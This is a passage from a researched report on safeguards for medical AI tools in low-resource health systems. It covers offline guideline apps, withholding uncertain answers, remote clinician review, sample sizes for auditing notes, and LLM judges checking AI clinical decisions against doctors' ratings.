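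There are probably far more errors than published cases, especially in remote places. Telangana cancelled cards without notice, so a family may not know about the decision, and Masood told South First that people often learn only months later. Someone then has to bring the case to a lawyer, a nonprofit or a reporter, most of whom work in cities. Bee lived in Hyderabad, where ASEEM is based. A widow with the same problem in a distant village might have bought more expensive rice and eaten less without anyone reporting it.

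Officials can also withhold evidence. In a separate Pulitzer Center article, a journalist on the Telangana investigation describes requesting government files under India's freedom of information law. An appeals authority ordered their release, but the files never arrived. Frontline workers may also have reasons to keep quiet, particularly if they have handed out food against instructions.

Official statistics can improve when a system excludes people. South First reports that the government has verified nearly 98% of the nutrition programme's beneficiaries but won't say whether the rest were left out. At Shyamla Devi's centre, 12 children disappeared from the app. If such a centre had 40 children on its list and the app had verified 28 of them, its rate would be 70%. Removing the other 12 from the list would raise the rate to 100%, even though those children still come every morning.

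## Tests of substitutes for local oversight

When an AI tool gives a doubtful answer, a nurse at a remote health post usually has no local help like the nonprofit Bismillah Bee could turn to in her city. Developers have therefore tried other safeguards. They have put medical guidelines on phones for offline use, programmed tools to withhold uncertain answers, and passed cases to distant clinicians. Researchers have also tested whether one AI system can audit another.

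### Guidelines on a phone

Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, describes an app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, where the internet connection comes and goes and few nurses have full midwifery training. The app is meant to do the job of a reference book or a senior colleague. It answers a question in three steps, all on the device:

1. A small model converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
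2. The app compares that list with the lists for 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents and picks the three closest passages.
3. An LLM, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, reads the question and the passages and writes an answer that cites them.

An LLM has to be compressed to fit on a phone. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which normally take 16 bits each. Rounding them to four bits shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size. Ren found that this rounding did little damage. In a test without the guideline passages, the answers contained 33% of the key facts on a physician's list with four-bit weights and 32% with 16-bit weights. The number of weights mattered much more. Models with about 30 billion weights, too many for an ordinary phone, gave nearly half the key facts and produced harmful answers about half as often as the phone's four-billion-weight model.

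The finished app gave 28% of the key facts on 312 Kenyan cases written by nurses. Another LLM, acting as judge, rated 16% of the app's answers potentially harmful and one dangerous, but a second AI check found the dangerous rating was a false alarm. Gemma 3n, a rival model of the same size, gave 35% of the key facts but had 11 answers rated dangerous, and the second check confirmed about ten of them. Gemma 3n's errors in the tests included a syphilis dose about a tenth of the correct one.

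Ren chose the model that gave fewer facts and made fewer dangerous errors. That seems right for a nurse with nobody to ask, but an answer that leaves out most of the key facts can also hurt a patient if the nurse takes it as complete. Even with no dangerous answers found in 312, the true rate could be almost 1%.

The guideline passages made the answers slightly worse on average, since the same model gave 33% of the key facts without them. Ren kept them because the citations let a nurse check an answer against its source. How much the passages help depends on what the search finds. When the question mentioned "severe nausea" in pregnancy, the app named several drugs. When the question used the medical term for the same condition, hyperemesis gravidarum, the search returned a definition and a student exercise, and the app recommended only "an antiemetic".

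Approved sources can also disagree. Ren found 16 conflicts, including one between two WHO documents, where one puts the start of active labour at 4 centimetres of dilatation and the other at 5.

One failure came from the 16-bit arithmetic that the tablet's graphics chip uses to save time. Once the question, passages and answer together passed about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the output became an endless string of asterisks. This happened every time the same input was run on that chip, but not on the main processor, which uses 32-bit numbers. Ren therefore capped the total at 4,096 tokens. The app runs on the main processor by default because that works on more devices. A nurse would notice a screen full of asterisks but might not notice a wrong dose. A developer who tested the model only on a server might have missed the fault.

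The app took a median of 43 seconds to answer on the main processor of an expensive tablet, and Ren expects cheaper devices to be slower. The tests used only English, although nurses in Zanzibar speak Swahili. No nurse has used MAM-AI with patients in a study, because a funding delay stopped the planned field test. AI judges produced all the safety scores, and Ren acknowledges lacking the clinical expertise to confirm the errors they found.

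### A laptop that never connects

In *Aletheia*, Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) went further and built an offline-only diagnostic tool of the same name for Ugandan health centres. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on cases weighted towards East African diseases, then compressed it from 6.18 to 1.93 gigabytes to run on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. Aletheia first suggests questions for the patient, then tests, and offers a likely diagnosis only after the clinician enters the results. Each step takes 40–60 seconds, so waiting for all three takes two to three minutes. A clinical officer who sees 80–120 patients a day has less than five minutes for each.

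The published evaluation had only ten cases. Aletheia ranked the right diagnosis first in eight and among its top three in all ten. With so few cases, its true rate of ranking the right diagnosis first could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Even that range is probably too favourable, because the cases came from the same templates as most of the training data. The tests Aletheia recommended matched the expected ones only 20% of the time, though some near misses counted as failures might have been clinically acceptable.

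The probabilities Aletheia attached to its diagnoses were also unreliable. Its calibration error, the average gap between those probabilities and how often the diagnoses were right, was 27.5 percentage points, and calibration was worst for the most critical conditions. Walusimbi and colleagues therefore tell users to rely on the order of the diagnoses, not the percentages.

Two of the paper's authors, both clinicians, have tried Aletheia on cases from their own practice and found most of its suggestions plausible. They had no formal study protocol, so this is weak evidence. Two other authors run a company that intends to sell the tool.

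Aletheia's most useful safeguard is probably an ordinary program that checks each question before it reaches the model. If the wording suggests a request for a drug dose, the program refuses it, so the refusal doesn't depend on the model following instructions, which the LLM in the Nigerian study failed to do when it gave priority to high blood pressure. The program made no mistakes on 21 test questions, but only nine of them needed blocking, so it could still miss more than a quarter of such requests. Because the program withholds doses, the clinic still needs a dosing chart. MAM-AI instead gives standard doses and tells the nurse to confirm them against the local protocol.

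A tool that never connects to the internet can't change without the clinic knowing, and it can't leak patients' data online. But Aletheia also has no way to report how people use it or to receive a corrected model. Suppose a supervisor visits a clinic every three months with a memory card, collects the logs and installs any updates. If the tool gives a dangerous answer the day after a visit, the developer won't see it for almost three months, and the correction won't arrive until the visit after that, so the clinic could use the faulty version for nearly six months. MAM-AI can be installed from a memory card, and its guideline collection has a version number, so a supervisor could at least tell which edition of the guidelines each phone has.

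### Withholding uncertain answers

Developers use selective prediction to try to imitate a good colleague who admits when she doesn't know. The software shows an answer only if some measure of the answer's reliability is high enough. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the decision to the user.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on bone and joint records, using 5,000 records in English, Hindi and Punjabi. The system sorted each record into one of six categories, but withheld the answer if the model's confidence was low, if the symptoms in the record didn't support the category, or if the language made an error more likely. It answered 72.3% of the cases and got 84.4% of those right, compared with 71.5% when it had to answer every case.

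Those percentages imply that the number of wrong answers fell from about 1,425 to 564. But the system withheld about 1,385 answers, and roughly 520 of those were correct. If a specialist takes over those cases, withholding the answers is probably worthwhile. If nobody does, the clinic gets fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, about 3,050 instead of 3,575. The test used old records, so no clinician dealt with a withheld case.

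Abstention also requires a signal that distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and Ren couldn't find one for MAM-AI. The obvious candidate, how closely a guideline passage matched the question, ranked a relevant passage above an irrelevant one only 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The strictest cutoff Ren tried discarded three-quarters of the best passages, and most of the passages it kept still weren't specific enough.

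Even a good signal may not have the intended effect on people. Developers usually assume that a clinician who gets no answer from the AI decides as she would have without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read about real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these.

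Each clinician first handled three cases without AI and then six with it. At random, about half saw all of the AI's predictions in those six cases. For the others, the software hid the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or hidden, or would have been if the clinician had had the AI:

| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI prediction hidden |
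|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions almost eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a missing pneumonia prediction to mean that the patient didn't have pneumonia, or may have concentrated on the conditions for which the AI did show a prediction. However, everyone in the group with hidden predictions had to confirm beforehand that a hidden prediction implied nothing either way.

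The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference from the first column. But the experiment favored selective prediction, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct, a level of accuracy no real system could match.

Among clinicians who had never used such tools, the share of needed treatments missed was 13 percentage points higher when the AI abstained than when they worked without AI. Among experienced users, it was 2 points higher. The study was too small to establish that the two groups differ, but the possibility matters because many frontline workers would be new to AI. A message such as "Pneumonia not assessed: count the child's breaths" might work better than a polite deferral, though the experiment did not test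 one.

### Where a withheld case goes

The clinicians in that experiment could decide for themselves. But a community health worker may have asked the AI because she couldn't decide on her own, so withholding an answer helps her only if someone else gives her one.

*ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for India's ASHAs that told them when it couldn't answer a clinical question and forwarded the question to nurse-midwives. Over 107 days it forwarded 264 questions and sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 prompts asking whether they could answer one. They said yes to 1,491 (about 22%). The chatbot sent the ASHA an answer only if at least three nurse-midwives agreed on it. Because each question received only 2.3 replies on average, just 19 questions (7%) got an agreed answer.

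Those answers took an average of 59 hours to reach the ASHA, who had usually found an answer elsewhere by then. Requiring three matching replies protects against one nurse's mistake, but it left most questions without an agreed answer. A safer design for urgent questions might send the first nurse's reply immediately, label it as one person's opinion and have the others check it later.

Also, many patients referred to a clinic don't go. In a Rwandan trial of eye screening, 51.5% of patients with AI-supported screening completed their referral, compared with 39.6% without AI, according to *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*. Even at the higher rate, a tool that refers every uncertain case would leave about half of those patients without a specialist's opinion.

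### Review from a distance

Remote review replaces the second opinion an on-site colleague would give. It can work much faster than it did for the ASHAs. Jacaranda Health's PROMPTS service in Kenya answers about 86% of women's messages automatically and passes the rest to trained staff, who are on duty day and night. They respond to high-priority messages within a minute, according to *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*.

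*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) describes a service in which doctors and patient coordinators checked the chatbot's answers. In 24 weeks they received 1,797 answers, about 11 a day. They marked 76% as accurate and complete and 18% as inaccurate or incomplete. Some of the answers in the second group merely left something out, and doctors' corrections often reflected their own preferences, so not all of these answers were dangerous.

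| Service | What people review | Average or stated delay |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTS | About 14% of messages | Within 1 minute for high priority |
| Expert-in-the-loop chatbot | About 11 answers a day | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| ASHABot | Questions the chatbot couldn't answer | 31 hours for one nurse-midwife's reply, 59 hours for an agreed answer |

Staffing probably explains much of the difference. Jacaranda has people whose job is to answer messages, while ASHABot relied on nurse-midwives with plenty of other work. A delay of nearly three hours is acceptable for a question about eye drops but not for a woman bleeding after childbirth.

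*CataractBot* (2024), which describes a chatbot for cataract patients, found that checking answers and updating the chatbot's information increased doctors' workload. Patients saw the automated answer before a doctor had checked it, so they could act on a mistake before anyone corrected it. Holding every answer until a doctor had checked it would prevent this, but patients would lose the quick replies that make a chatbot attractive. One proposed compromise is to reuse answers that doctors have repeatedly approved.

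Remote review might save physicians a useful amount of time, but far from enough to replace missing doctors. In the simulated study *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system drafted a medical note and a message to the patient, and a physician edited them before approving the message. This took about 40% less of the physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could handle five patients in the time that three used to take. The physicians thought that 40% of the sections needed edits that were probably clinically relevant, so they could hardly have saved more time by skimming the drafts.

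Distant experts make mistakes too. In an Indian pilot of cervical cancer screening, remote experts assessed photographs taken in primary health centres. *Bringing Cervical Cancer Screening Closer to Women* reports that, compared with tissue samples, the experts detected 86.7% of the women with disease but cleared only 32% of those without it. Women who have a tissue sample taken are more likely to have suspicious-looking photographs, so the experts might do better across all the women screened. Still, a programme that treated the experts' opinions as correct when testing an AI would blame the AI for some of the experts' errors.

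Review can also measure a tool's errors while protecting patients. The health nonprofit Noora Health uses AI to find emergencies among messages from Indian families with new babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) explains that the nonprofit's nurses can see which messages the software flagged and override its decisions in either direction. Each override adds to a running count of false alarms and missed emergencies.

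Noora Health originally used an LLM to classify each message. Staff could understand its mistakes only by reading its explanations one message at a time, which was impractical at that volume. The organisation has since built a system with explicit rules, partly so that staff can trace an error to the rule that caused it.

### How many notes to read

Most programmes can't have a clinician read everything, so a supervisor might read a random sample of notes each month instead. This replaces some of the monitoring a well-staffed hospital would do. Whether it works depends largely on the sample size.

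If a share *p* of all notes contains harmful advice, the chance that a random sample of *n* notes contains none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a rate of 5% and 30 notes, that is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, or 21%. In about one month in five, the supervisor would find nothing wrong with a tool that gives harmful advice to one patient in 20. Rarer errors need much larger samples:

| True rate of harmful advice | Chance that 30 notes contain none | Notes needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
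|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 |

At five minutes a note, reading 299 notes takes about 25 hours. Even that gives only a good chance of finding one harmful case, which a supervisor could easily dismiss as a fluke. If a sample of 30 notes contains no harmful cases, the true rate of harmful cases could still be almost 10%.

These figures also depend on the supervisor recognising every piece of harmful advice. If she recognises only half, a 5% rate looks like 2.5% to her, and the chance of a clean month rises from 21% to 47%. The reviewers in the Kenyan studies often disagreed about errors, so a supervisor could realistically miss some.

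Clinics can share the work by pooling their samples. Suppose 20 clinics each send a supervisor 30 notes a month. The rate of harmful advice is 1% at 19 of the clinics and 20% at the other, perhaps because its phones run an old version of the software. The supervisor would find about 12 harmful cases among the 600 notes, or 2%. She might reasonably conclude that the tool is doing fairly well everywhere, although about half of the harmful cases come from one clinic.

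Counting each clinic separately solves most of this problem without requiring more notes. If the supervisor investigates every clinic with three or more harmful cases in its 30 notes, she has about a 96% chance of catching the bad clinic in any month, and only about a 6% chance of investigating any of the 19 good clinics. The method works here because the bad clinic is so much worse than the others, and it would usually miss a clinic with a 3% rate.

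### AI that audits AI

An LLM can read every note cheaply, so an AI auditor could in principle replace audits of small samples, provided its judgements agree with doctors'.

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 patient cases in stages. Most were heart patients from a Chinese and an American hospital. At each stage, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and decided on tests, treatment and whether the patient could go home. An LLM judge rated how much harm each decision could have caused. For a sample of 300 complete runs, three people with clinical backgrounds also rated every decision, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements.

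The clinicians' ratings show why auditing only final diagnoses isn't enough. In the Chinese hospital's cases, 55% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Most often, the AI left out something urgent. No patient was at risk, because nobody acted on the AI's decisions.

The judge was much less reliable at assessing harm than at assessing diagnoses. Its agreement with the clinicians (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 on whether a decision was clinically unacceptable and 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe. It rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, while the clinicians rated 23.5% unsafe.

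These figures imply that the judge flagged about 72% of the decisions that the clinicians considered unsafe. The clinicians agreed with only about a third of its flags, and they considered unsafe about 13% of the decisions it cleared. Doctors who read only the flagged decisions would halve their reading but miss about 28% of the unsafe ones. Reading a random half would miss about 50%, so the judge helps, but not enough to assume that the decisions it clears are safe.

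The clinicians are also an imperfect standard. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, their agreement on whether each error could cause moderate or severe harm was only 0.16. This figure isn't directly comparable with the judge's 0.21, but some of the judge's apparent mistakes are surely cases where doctors disagree with each other.

AI judges can be too lenient as well. Ren compared its judge with physicians on a separate set of answers before using it on MAM-AI. The judge gave credit for about 32% of the requirements that physicians had marked as unmet. GPT-5 made this mistake less often, but it was too strict overall. A programme can't assume that a newer or larger judge will agree better with its doctors.

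A sample read by doctors can correct for a biased judge, and Chen and colleagues used this method for their main results. Suppose an AI auditor flags 500 of a clinic's 1,000 notes. Doctors read 50 flagged notes and find 17 harmful ones, then read 50 unflagged notes and find six. This gives an estimate of 170 harmful notes in the flagged half and 60 in the other half, or 230 in all. The clinic gets a reasonable estimate from 100 notes, and it is less than half the auditor's count. But most patients given harmful advice would be among the 900 whose notes no doctor read.

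Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after someone catches an error. For 150 errors, they either told the AI only that its decision had been rejected and asked it to reconsider, or explained the problem and what to do instead. Rejection alone fixed 25% of the errors, while the explanation fixed 74%.

However, a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe decision followed 30% of the full corrections within the next two stages, compared with 20% of the bare rejections. Chen and colleagues think the AI sometimes kept relying on a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Full corrections still worked better overall. About 40% of those cases ended with the error fixed and no new danger, compared with at most 15% after a bare rejection. But only someone who knows the right answer can write a full correction. A health worker who only suspects a mistake can do little more than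 reject the advice, which left three out of four errors uncorrected in this test.
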